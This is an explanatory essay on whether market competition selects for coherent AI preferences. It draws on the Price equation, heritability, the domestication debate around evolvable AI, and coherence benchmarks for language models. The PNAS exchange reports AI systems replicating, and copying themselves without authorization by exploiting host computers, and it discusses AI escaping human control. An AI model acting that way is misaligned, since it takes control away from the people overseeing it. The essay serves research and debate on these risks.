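# Whether coherence is inherited across AI model generations, and how strongly competition can select for it

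## The selection argument for coherent AI and the conditions it needs

The selection argument for coherent AI holds that if developers and customers keep dropping the most wasteful AI systems, those that remain will behave more and more like agents with a single consistent set of goals. Systems whose choices undo one another waste money and effort, and rivals can take advantage of them. AI safety researchers care about this because many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume an AI that pursues consistent goals, and selection would give a reason to expect one even if nobody set out to build it.

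The argument takes its form from evolutionary biology. Selection can make AI models more coherent over generations only if models differ in coherence, the more coherent ones leave more successors, and those successors inherit their coherence.

### What coherence means

Coherence is the degree to which a model's choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes, whatever that ranking is. The idea comes from expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out the theory's four requirements for preferences between "prospects", which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least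 as high as C. The other two requirements concern risk. Independence means that an agent that prefers A to B still does after the same chance of a third prospect is mixed into both. Continuity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B if that chance is low enough.

A mathematical theorem links these requirements to behavior. An agent that meets all four acts as if it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and always took the action with the highest expected utility:

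EU(a) = Σₛ Cr(s) · U(sₐ)

Here Cr(s) is the probability the agent assigns to a state of the world s, and U(sₐ) is the utility of the outcome of action a in that state. If we measure utility in money, a coin toss that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4 = £3. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate expected utility internally.

The theorem also distinguishes only coherent systems from incoherent ones, whereas selection needs differences of degree. A real system may rank most options consistently but have circular preferences among a few, and a tester can count how many. Such tests exist for language models, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites several in which the models behaved largely in line with expected utility theory.

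An agent whose preferences form a cycle can lose money to what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for any swap it likes. It starts with A. A trader sells it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent ends up with A, as it started, but is three dollars poorer and willing to repeat the trades.

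An agent that foresees the third trade could refuse the second. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, concedes that this blocks the simple version and rearranges the offers. The trader first offers to let the agent keep A for a small fee. If the agent declines, the trader will offer B, and if it declines that too, a free choice between C and A. The agent reasons backwards. At the last step it would choose C over A, so the middle step is really a choice between B and C, and it would choose B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus the fee and B. Since the agent prefers A to B by more than the fee, it pays the fee to keep A, which it already owned.

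Coherence does not limit what an agent may want. A trading program that always prefers more profit and one that always prefers less are equally coherent. They differ in value content, which is what a model prefers rather than how consistently it prefers it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that, as a result, any history of behavior fits some utility function, since the function could rank that exact history above every other. Even the victim of the money pump might have wanted to hold A, C, B and A in that order. A coherence score is therefore meaningful only after the tester has decided which outcomes count as the same.

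Coherence and value content can also affect each other a little. As Bales points out, an agent with a three-way preference cycle must give up one of the three preferences to become transitive. Making the agent more coherent therefore changes part of what it values. The change can be small. In an example from AI Impacts, a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a wish to ride dolphins.

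### From exploitability to selection

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the selection argument in a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He compared economics with evolution. Competitors profit from finding an agent's irrational habits and taking its money, which pushes the agent toward rationality. Competing species also exploit one another's weaknesses, and natural selection then tends to remove those weaknesses. He argued that both pressures act only on behavior that competitors are exploiting at the time. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to go further and fix flaws that nobody had yet exploited, but it would do so by redesigning itself, not through competition among many systems.

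*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) still holds that strong AI systems competing in markets should show coherent preferences, at least enough to keep them out of money pumps. Bales gives the fullest account of how this might come about. Developers keep, deploy and improve their most capable systems and abandon the rest. Engineers contribute to this selection by deciding what to work on, and investors and customers contribute by deciding where to spend their money. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, then selecting for capability also selects against exploitability, even if nobody involved knows what transitivity is.

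Whether any such pressure exists is disputed. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, rest on substantive assumptions that may well be false. Bales doubts that full immunity to money pumps is worth what it takes to achieve, because real exploiters mostly rely on fraud, force or better information, and because company boards survive fierce competition even though their majority voting can produce cyclic preferences. AI Impacts accepts that the pressure exists but grants that it may often be too weak to matter.

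### Lewontin's conditions and Hendrycks's case

Even if the pressure is real, it will change a population of AI models over the generations only if the population meets certain conditions. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the standard description of these conditions in biology. It reduces Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations.

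Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so the correlation between parents and offspring could come from genes or culture. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Both points help the argument apply to AI, because models have no genes and a growing market may have room for every product while some product lines multiply faster than others.

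In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith corrects the third principle by observing that the trait has to be heritable but success does not. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to success from then on. For AI, this means the successors of more coherent models have to be more coherent than the successors of less coherent ones. Godfrey-Smith also describes a case of pure culling, in which a disease kills one type faster than another and nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he considers culling only one part of evolution by natural selection, which also requires reproduction. Customers who abandon an erratic model similarly raise the average coherence of the models in use, but this gain carries over to later models only if they descend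 in some way from the ones customers kept.

The best-known argument that AI development meets the three conditions comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He worries about selfishness, by which he means behavior that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, but his argument for the conditions is general. He expects variation because many developers will build AIs for armies, companies and private users, who want different things, and because groups of varied systems often decide better than any single one. He expects differential success because some systems will attract more users and more imitators. He gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so the winning design spread into a competitor's product.

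Hendrycks calls heredity "retention", and his lecture slides on the same argument sort the routes to it into three kinds. Copying means running a downloaded model as it is. Modification covers adapting or fine-tuning an existing model, as well as training a new one from scratch with architectures and datasets that worked before. Imitation means that AIs learn behavior from other AIs. He considers any influence of one generation on the next enough, because it makes retention greater than zero.

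That standard is high enough for Hendrycks's question of whether natural selection applies to AI at all, but too low for the argument about coherence. Two models with the same architecture will resemble each other in speed and running cost, which is little evidence of whether the consistency of their choices also carries over. According to the slides, the intensity of selection depends on how much competition and variation there is. Hendrycks expects a great deal of both, and imagines generations passing in minutes. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) questions the analogy itself, arguing that intelligent planning changes what selection favors, which would make AI development closer to domestication.

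### Heritability as a slope

To get from "some resemblance" to a quantity, biologists use heritability. One definition is the share of a trait's variation that genes account for, which is no use where there are no genes. Godfrey-Smith works with a more abstract one that needs no theory of how inheritance happens. Plot each offspring's trait value against its parent's, draw the straight line that fits best, and take its slope:

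heritability = Cov(offspring, parent) / Var(parent)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives an illustration in which the line relating children's height to their parents' average height has a slope of 0.75. If one couple's average height is four inches greater than another's, the line predicts that their children will be three inches taller.

In a hypothetical AI version of the same exercise, four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a hundred-point test of coherence. Each has one successor, and the successors score 71, 74, 82 and 85. The slope is 0.5, so a gap of ten points between two parents predicts a gap of five between their successors. The average also rises from 75 to 78, which the slope does not measure. Selection did not cause this rise, since every model left exactly one successor. Perhaps the developers all got better at training.

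Suppose only the two best models have successors. These parents average 85, ten points above the whole group, and that difference is the selection differential. Breeders predict the response to selection by multiplying the differential by the heritability, which here gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. The two successors average 83.5, compared with 78 if all four models had left one, so the actual response is 5.5 points. The prediction is slightly low because the four data points do not lie exactly on the line.

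Selection may fail to change a population even when heritability is high. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example by the philosopher Robert Brandon in which the trait is wealth and its heritability is 0.74. Twelve people fall into three equal classes. Two of the richest have two children each, two of the poorest have none, and everyone else has one. But some children end up a class below their parents, so the new generation has the same three equal classes. Selection raised average wealth, but faulty transmission lowered it by the same amount. Training that reduced coherence slightly in every generation could cancel selection for coherence in the same way.

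The slope also depends on how designs pass from parent to offspring. *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (De Carlo, Ferrante and colleagues, 2021) tested this with simulated robots whose bodies were made of bricks and motorized joints around a core. The researchers evolved populations of 100 robots for 50 generations, selecting for speed over 30 seconds on a flat floor. They compared two ways of encoding a robot's design. The direct encoding was a tree that listed every module. The indirect encoding, called an L-system, was a set of growth rules that a program expanded step by step into a body, with a second component that set the controller's connections. For the first generation, the researchers plotted each child's traits against the average of its parents' traits.

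| Trait | Slope, direct encoding | Slope, growth rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of limbs | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Size | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Proportion | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Balance | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Speed | 0.74 | 0.35 |

Speed was twice as heritable under the direct encoding as under the growth rules. De Carlo and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions, because under the growth rules many elements had to fit together before any of them helped, so good parents often had poor children. Higher heritability helped the directly encoded robots gain speed faster over the first ten generations, although the growth-rule population began with more variety and more fast individuals. The two encodings also handled the robots' controllers differently, so the experiment cannot isolate a single cause.

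The slopes also changed over time. At first they tended to fall under the direct encoding and rise under the growth rules, where they later became erratic. By then, the robots under the growth rules were so similar that the line was fitted to a single tight cluster of points. A researcher estimating the heritability of coherence from a few leading models with similar scores would face the same difficulty.

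The heritability of a trait such as speed or coherence depends on the population and the copying process, and a change in that process can halve it.

### How developers make a frontier model, and what could be its parent

For AI models, the copying process is how developers build one model after another. They build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, in stages. In pretraining, they usually start with a large neural network whose weights (its internal numbers) are random. They adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but has no settled way of answering questions or carrying out tasks.

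In post-training, developers train the base model further on sample answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* traces the goal-directed behavior of modern systems to this stage, and describes a view that a model's preferences are simply whatever the training reinforced. If so, post-training also has a large effect on how coherent the model is.

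The developer then tests the candidates, chooses one, and releases it by selling access or publishing its weights. Customers judge only this final product. By then, engineers have already discarded many training runs and intermediate versions, so a lot of selection happens before any market is involved.

When an update continues training from an existing model's weights, that model is its parent, much as a dividing bacterium is the parent of the new cells. A new pretraining run from random weights has no such parent. Instead, the developer reuses the recipe from last time, which includes the data, code, training methods, written specifications and tests, and revises it in light of what went wrong. Older models, possibly including some from other companies, may also have written some of the new model's training text or graded its answers, which makes them parents in another sense. In biology,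 researchers plot offspring against the average of their two parents, but there is no agreed way to average a set of weights, a recipe and the older models that helped with training.

The choice affects what counts as inheritance. The biologist John Endler's version of the conditions, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, requires the resemblance between parents and offspring to be at least partly independent of a shared environment. Developers use much of the same public text and aim at many of the same public tests, so any new model will somewhat resemble any model from the year before, even one it doesn't descend from. Only resemblance beyond that level is evidence of heredity.

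Inside a single company, it is harder to separate a model's environment from what it inherits. Suppose a developer checks every model for contradictory choices and retrains the ones that fail. A researcher who treats the old weights as the parent would count that check as part of the environment, while one who treats the recipe as the parent would count it as part of what the new model inherits. The second view fits market competition better, because the income from a successful model pays for another round of the same recipe, often with none of the old weights. It also reduces the population under selection to a few developers' recipes, however many models each developer sells.

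## Telling selected change from designed change

If the average AI model is more coherent this year than last year, customers may have moved to the more coherent lineages, or developers may have made each new model more coherent than its predecessor, regardless of sales. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates these two contributions exactly.

### The Price equation

Suppose two lineages, A and B, each have half the market. A's current model scores 0.6 on a coherence test that runs from 0 to 1, and B's scores 0.4, so the average is 0.50. A generation later, A has 70% of the market. Its new model scores 0.62, and B's scores 0.50. The new average is 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.584, a rise of 0.084.

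A's growth contributed the amount the average rises when the shares change but the scores stay the same. With 70% of the market at 0.6 and 30% at 0.4, the average is 0.54, which is 0.040 higher than before. This increase is due to selection. A's score also rose by 0.02 and B's by 0.10, which at the new shares adds 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.044. This second increase is transmission change, which covers every difference between a model and its own successor, including whatever the developers altered on purpose.

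The same two steps work for any number of lineages. Write q for a lineage's old share, q′ for its new share, z for its old score and Δz for the change in its score. The change in the average is then

Δz̄ = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′Δz

where Σ means adding up over the lineages. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* treats this as the product rule from calculus, applied to changes of any size. An average is a sum of shares multiplied by scores, so it can move because the shares move or because the scores do.

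Price wrote the equation in terms of relative fitness, w, which is a lineage's new share divided by its old one. For A this is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and for B it is 0.6. Putting qw in place of q′ turns the first sum into the average of w × z minus the average of z. Since relative fitness always averages 1, that is the same as the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. The second sum becomes the average of w × Δz. So, as Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it,

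Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where E means the average over the old population. In the example the covariance is 0.54 − 0.50 = 0.040, and the other term is half of (1.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.10), or 0.044.

Gardner also rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. Here the variance is 0.01 and the slope is 4, because relative fitness rises by 0.8 over a gap of 0.2 in coherence. The selection term would have been zero if the lineages had been equally coherent or had grown at the same rate.

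The covariance is the selection differential, with each model weighted by how much of the next generation descends from it. It does not account for how much of the parents' advantage their successors kept. A led B by 0.20, but A's successor led B's by only 0.12, so the heritability is 0.6 and the response to selection is 0.6 × 0.040 = 0.024. A direct comparison gives the same figure, because the new models would have averaged 0.56 instead of 0.584 if both lineages had kept half the market.

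So there are two defensible answers to how much of the rise selection caused. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank derived a version of the equation that gives the smaller one. It adds the covariance of fitness with the successors' scores, here 0.024, to the plain average of the changes in score, here 0.060. According to *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), the philosopher Samir Okasha strongly favored this version because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term. However, this version has to include changes that never happen. If very sick animals never breed but would pass on a badly distorted trait if they did, it counts that distortion, while the original equation leaves it out. For AI models, it would require a guess about the coherence of the next model from a company that has gone out of business.

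### Why rising coherence is not evidence of selection

Suppose the successors score exactly what they did in the example, 0.62 and 0.50, but A's share of the market goes a different way.

| A's new share | New average | Selection | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.584 | +0.040 | +0.044 |
| 50% | 0.560 | 0 | +0.060 |
| 30% | 0.536 | −0.040 | +0.076 |

Average coherence rises in every row, even the last, where customers are leaving the more coherent lineage. An observer who saw only the averages in that row would probably conclude that the market was rewarding coherence.

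In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) ran the same comparison over 20 generations of simulated singers. Each generation had 1,000 singers, who each learned from five members of the generation before, and Nettle tracked how unpredictable their songs were. In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose teachers at random but tended to forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In a third, singers with complicated songs had more prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners simplified what they heard enough to outweigh that advantage. Songs became steadily simpler in all three simulations, and the curves showing the decline look almost identical.

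Biologists can usually infer selection from a sustained change in one direction, because DNA is copied faithfully and mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, so the transmission term is close to zero in most cases. As Nettle argues, culture is different because people change what they learn in consistent directions. In laboratory chains where each participant passes a story or an artificial language to exactly one other person, selection is impossible because everyone has one descendant. Regular grammar and familiar musical rhythms still emerge, often within a few rounds.

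AI development must be closer to culture than to genetics in this respect, because developers work to make each model different from the last. Like a laboratory chain, a company that releases one model at a time and replaces each with one successor has no selection among its released models.

The equation is true by definition, and some critics have compared it to a footballer saying his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing but values it as a general definition of selection. Nettle adds that the covariance in one generation may not hold in the next.

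A positive covariance also doesn't show that coherence helped. In a market with two lineages, the two will almost always differ in both coherence and growth rate, so the covariance will rarely be zero. A might have grown because it was cheaper, or because B had an outage. Gardner deals with luck by replacing the fitness each parent happened to achieve with its expected fitness, averaged over everything that could have happened. That is a good definition, but nobody can observe the outcomes that didn't happen. In practice, telling a real advantage from drift takes many lineages or generations, and even then the cause may be something that tends to accompany coherence, such as general capability.

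### How Darwinian is AI development?

AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but so do many very different things. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* therefore places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions are matters of degree. Populations in one region are paradigm cases, in which selection can build complex adaptations out of small changes. Others are marginal, such as human empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear births. A developer's recipe looks rather like an empire, because the developer revises it continually and it earns more money in some years than in others.

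One dimension is the fidelity of heredity. In organisms such as plants and animals, DNA copying after repair introduces at most about one mutation per ten billion letters in each generation. A computer can copy model weights at least as reliably. But a model trained from random weights is not a copy of an earlier model's weights, so the fidelity that matters there is the heritability of coherence.

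Another dimension is how far success depends on an individual's intrinsic features. An antelope that outruns a lion because of its long legs survives because of an intrinsic feature, while one that lightning happens to miss survives by luck. Similarly, a model that spreads because its owner bundles it with popular office software succeeds for reasons that have little to do with its behavior.

Continuity is the extent to which small differences in design lead to small differences in success. When continuity is low, a slight change to a good design may ruin it, and a population cannot improve by small steps. The simulated robots that grew from a set of rules had this problem, since good parents often had poor offspring.

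In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that AI development is a marginal case. They accept that it meets Lewontin's conditions, but they reject Hendrycks's further claim that competition will therefore make AIs selfish. They think this claim depends on selection being blind.

Part of Boudry and Friederich's case is that AI companies borrow from each other. In paradigm cases of natural selection, offspring inherit from only a few parents and lineages form a branching tree. AI companies combine ideas from several rivals in their products, and they borrow even more freely where developers publish their work. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix in this way.

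Shared parentage would change the split between selection and transmission in the worked example. Suppose B's developer drew half of its new model from its own recipe and half from A's. A then counts as the parent of half of B's 30% as well as all of its own 70%, so its share of the parentage is 85%. The models, the market and the overall rise of 0.084 are unchanged, but the selection term increases from 0.040 to 0.070 and the transmission term falls from 0.044 to 0.014. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends the equation to cases where one thing is the parent of another only to a degree, but someone still has to decide what that degree is. Nettle quotes Godfrey-Smith's warning that with too many parents there are no parents at all, and a model that learned a little from every major competitor may have reached that point.

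Boudry and Friederich also expect AI to change by large leaps and wholesale replacements, whereas paradigm cases of evolution rely mostly on small variations. Engineers can make large changes because they have some understanding of what a change will do. Aircraft, for example, improved partly through trial and error but also because designers understood aerodynamics.

This foresight is the most important part of their argument. It affects both variation, when engineers choose which changes to try, and selection, when people choose which systems to keep. They think it matters more in selection, because intelligent selectors would determine what the process favored even if the variation were random.

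### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich conclude that breeding animals and plants is a better model for AI than evolution in the wild. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly meet that standard, because most choose their own mates. AI models meet it fully, because people decide which to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

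Domestication can reverse what natural selection usually favors. Breeders have made many kinds of dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Other breeders deliberately bred dogs to fight, so a domesticated system is not necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich give the example of a military that selects AI systems for being lethal.

They also consider whether market competition might make the process blind after all. Their main counterexample is aviation. Airlines competed hard for passengers, and flying became much safer because passengers wanted safety and regulators insisted on it.

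This reply addresses an argument about selfishness and has less force against the argument about coherence. If breeders want consistent behavior, domestication will favor coherence at least as effectively as the wild would. Customers who drop an erratic model are practicing what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best without aiming at a particular result. Customers may also select against coherence, since a model that agrees with whoever is talking to it could be popular but score badly on coherence.

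The analogy with breeding is imperfect because an AI developer who dislikes something in a model can retrain it, while a traditional dog breeder can choose which puppies to breed from but cannot rewrite their genes. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* counts both retraining and choosing what to release as domestication. In the Price equation, however, dropping a lineage contributes to the covariance term, while retraining contributes to the transmission term, over which traditional breeders had little influence.

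### The exchange over evolvable AI

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, take the prospect of wild evolution more seriously in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Even very simple digital organisms have evolved cheating and parasitism in such settings.

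The breeder scenario is more or less what Boudry and Friederich mean by domestication. Müller and colleagues find it less reassuring because developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. Farmers, by contrast, bred animals for traits such as milk yield that didn't affect whether people could control them. Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any human player without making them harder to control.

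Müller and colleagues also object that when anyone can copy and modify a published model, users, hobbyists and competitors all shape what succeeds, which looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that decentralized breeding is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, and he thinks this diversity makes AIs less likely to converge on one type. His point about diversity seems right for the content of AIs' values, but coherence could be an exception, because buyers who want completely different things from their models might all prefer one that does not undo its own work.

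Both sides agree that AI can evolve without waiting for random mutation, but they draw opposite lessons. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports the PNAS team's view that evolving AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, and quotes Steels calling its potential speed "deeply alarming". Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares borrowing useful code to how bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich argue that design and borrowing make the process less Darwinian. Both claims can be true, because design and borrowing can speed up the total change while reducing the part of it that selection explains.

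Boudry then sent PNAS a comment titled *Domesticated, not feral*. In it, he agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but calls the paper's assessment of how close that threat is "overstated". In his longer essay, he discusses one of the paper's examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents and a set of tests determines which of them produce offspring. He regards this as breeding too, because people wrote the tests.

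In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders of complex AI will be able to judge only its outward behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. They want regulation before the timing is certain because the worst outcome is the collapse of society.

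In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged dogs by outward behavior for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also objects that precaution can do harm, such as the air pollution deaths that followed from opposition to nuclear power. The disagreement on the central question is smaller than it looks, because Boudry would ban the release of self-replicating agents and thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose anyway.

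His point about dogs is fair as history but does not fully answer the worry about rare failures. If a breeder misses a rare fault, it affects one dog, while a developer may run the same model for millions of customers. Outward testing has limits for coherence too. If a model contradicts itself only in situations that testers and customers rarely encounter, the contradiction will not affect its market share.

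### What the two terms settle

Selection by people counts as real selection under the equation. The covariance depends on which lineages grew and how coherent they were, and it is the same whether a farmer, a customer or a lack of computing power determined which ones grew. Calling AI development domestication is therefore no reason to expect the selection term to be small. Design is a better reason, because if developers make large improvements to every lineage, most of the change in coherence will come from transmission, even in a fiercely competitive market.

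A large transmission term can still reflect competition. Suppose B's developer sees customers leaving for A and spends a year making its next model more consistent. B's score goes up because of competition, but the improvement counts as transmission. Companies, unlike biological species, can respond to selection before it happens. A selection term near zero would therefore rule out the version of the selection argument in which the market eliminates incoherent lineages, but not the version in which developers redesign their models because they fear losing customers.

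The split also depends on which models count as the population. For example, B's new model might be the best of ten training runs that averaged 0.43. If only released models count, B's whole gain of 0.10 is transmission. If the ten runs also count, 0.03 of the gain is transmission and 0.07 is selection inside the company.

The main question in the PNAS exchange is whether people will keep control of how AI reproduces, and an equation that describes a generation after the fact cannot answer that question about the future. In a second letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest how people might at least notice if they were losing control. They propose checking each AI system for five properties: whether it can create new instances on its own, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions, whether these can vary, whether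 anything selects among the variants, and what access the system has to the outside world. They would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records that include system prompts, merged models and the reward models used in training.

Rana and Singh want the records for safety audits, but the same records would identify the parents and successors needed to apply the Price equation. A researcher would also need each lineage's market share and every model's coherence score on a test that stayed the same across generations.

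## How coherence is measured and how much models differ in it

Competition can select for coherence only if the competing models differ in it. Several research groups have measured the coherence of language models since early 2025. On some of their tests, almost every current model is close to perfect, but on others even the best model fails one time in five.

### Forced choices and fitted rankings

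In most of the tests, a model chooses between two things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In a method called forced-choice elicitation, they showed a model two of these, labeled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, because a model's answers can vary between attempts and many models favor the option in a particular position. The answers give a percentage for each pair. For example, a model might choose the kayak over a coffee mug 76% of the time.

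Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only a small share of them, roughly 9,000, and let earlier answers guide which pairs to ask about next. They then fitted a random-utility model. This is a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility μ, and the utility the chooser feels at any moment varies around that average with a spread of σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

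P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. Suppose every σ is 1, and the kayak's average utility is one unit above the mug's, which is one unit above a pencil's. The formula gives 76% for the kayak over the mug, 76% for the mug over the pencil and 92% for the kayak over the pencil. If the language model really does choose the kayak over the pencil about 92% of the time, a single ranking with some noise describes its choices well. If it chooses the kayak over the pencil only 40% of the time, no set of utilities can match all three figures.

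Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities to some of the pairs and used them to predict choices on the rest. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50.3% of the time for a simulated model that answered at random. Across 23 models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also counted preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from tossing a coin for each pair. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

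*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a similar trend in 20 models. On items from the question site Quora, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. Some of this trend comes from weak models that tend to pick the same position whatever the options are. When the researchers excluded models with a strong tendency to do this, the Quora correlation weakened to −0.60. On a second set of items, it weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance in a sample of 13 models. The researchers still prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it.

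### Value ladders

Fitting a ranking to one fixed list of outcomes may be too easy a test of coherence. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay consistent when the options get slightly better or worse. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a "value ladder" of seven versions, with three worse than the original and three better. A ladder about a generator, for instance, might run from a poor-quality one to an excellent one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, and the researchers kept 100 ladders whose intended order GPT-5.5 could reliably recover.

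They then compared every rung with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, asking about each pair 20 times, or about 420,000 questions for a full set of ladders. A better rung should beat any given statement at least as often as a worse rung does. A model fails this test if, for example, it chooses the fourth rung over a statement 50% of the time but the fifth rung only 48% of the time. Each model's results form 3,000 seven-point curves, each showing how often the rungs of one ladder beat one statement. The model's "strict monotonicity" score is the percentage of curves that never dip.

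| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers, raised the scores of five of the six models and helped the GPT-5.4 models most. Nano, the smallest GPT-5.4 model, scored higher with reasoning than Standard, the largest, did without it. But reasoning lowered the score of the sixth model, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, by almost nine points.

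Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that coherence rises with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 Standard whether reasoning was on or off, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly more than Standard with reasoning on. The researchers conjecture that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the smaller model more coherent.

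Confusion about which rung is better does not explain the failures. When directly comparing two rungs of the same ladder with reasoning off, GPT-5.4 Standard chose the better one 99.0% of the time. Yet almost 59% of its curves contained a dip, where it chose the better rung less often than the worse one when it compared each with the same third statement.

Strict monotonicity is a harsh measure, though, because a curve fails if it dips at even one of its six steps. If dips were independent, a model that got each step right 92% of the time would pass on only about 61% of its curves, since 0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61. The 16 configurations in the study averaged 59.5%. A curve constrained never to dip also fitted the win rates closely, with an average R² of 0.93 (1 is a perfect fit). So the typical model's win rates follow the expected order at most steps, with occasional dips.

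The measure is also lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. A flat curve can be reasonable, since a statement about ending a war should beat every version of a statement about a generator. But it can also mean that the model ignores the rungs. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and unusually flat curves. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest figure of any model. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.

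Ajayi and colleagues report that models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom, where reasoning also helped least. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. That may be true, but only three ladders on personal freedom and one on religion remained after the researchers discarded unsuitable ones. GPT-5.4 Standard's improvement on religion from 7% to 10% is one extra curve out of 30.

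### Trade-offs and investments

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) got a more discouraging result in *Beyond Mimicry*, which tested how models respond to rising stakes. They told a model to maximize its points in a game where choosing the number 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as a cut in the model's computing power, closer human oversight or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned free time. They asked each of eight models about every severity level 50 times.

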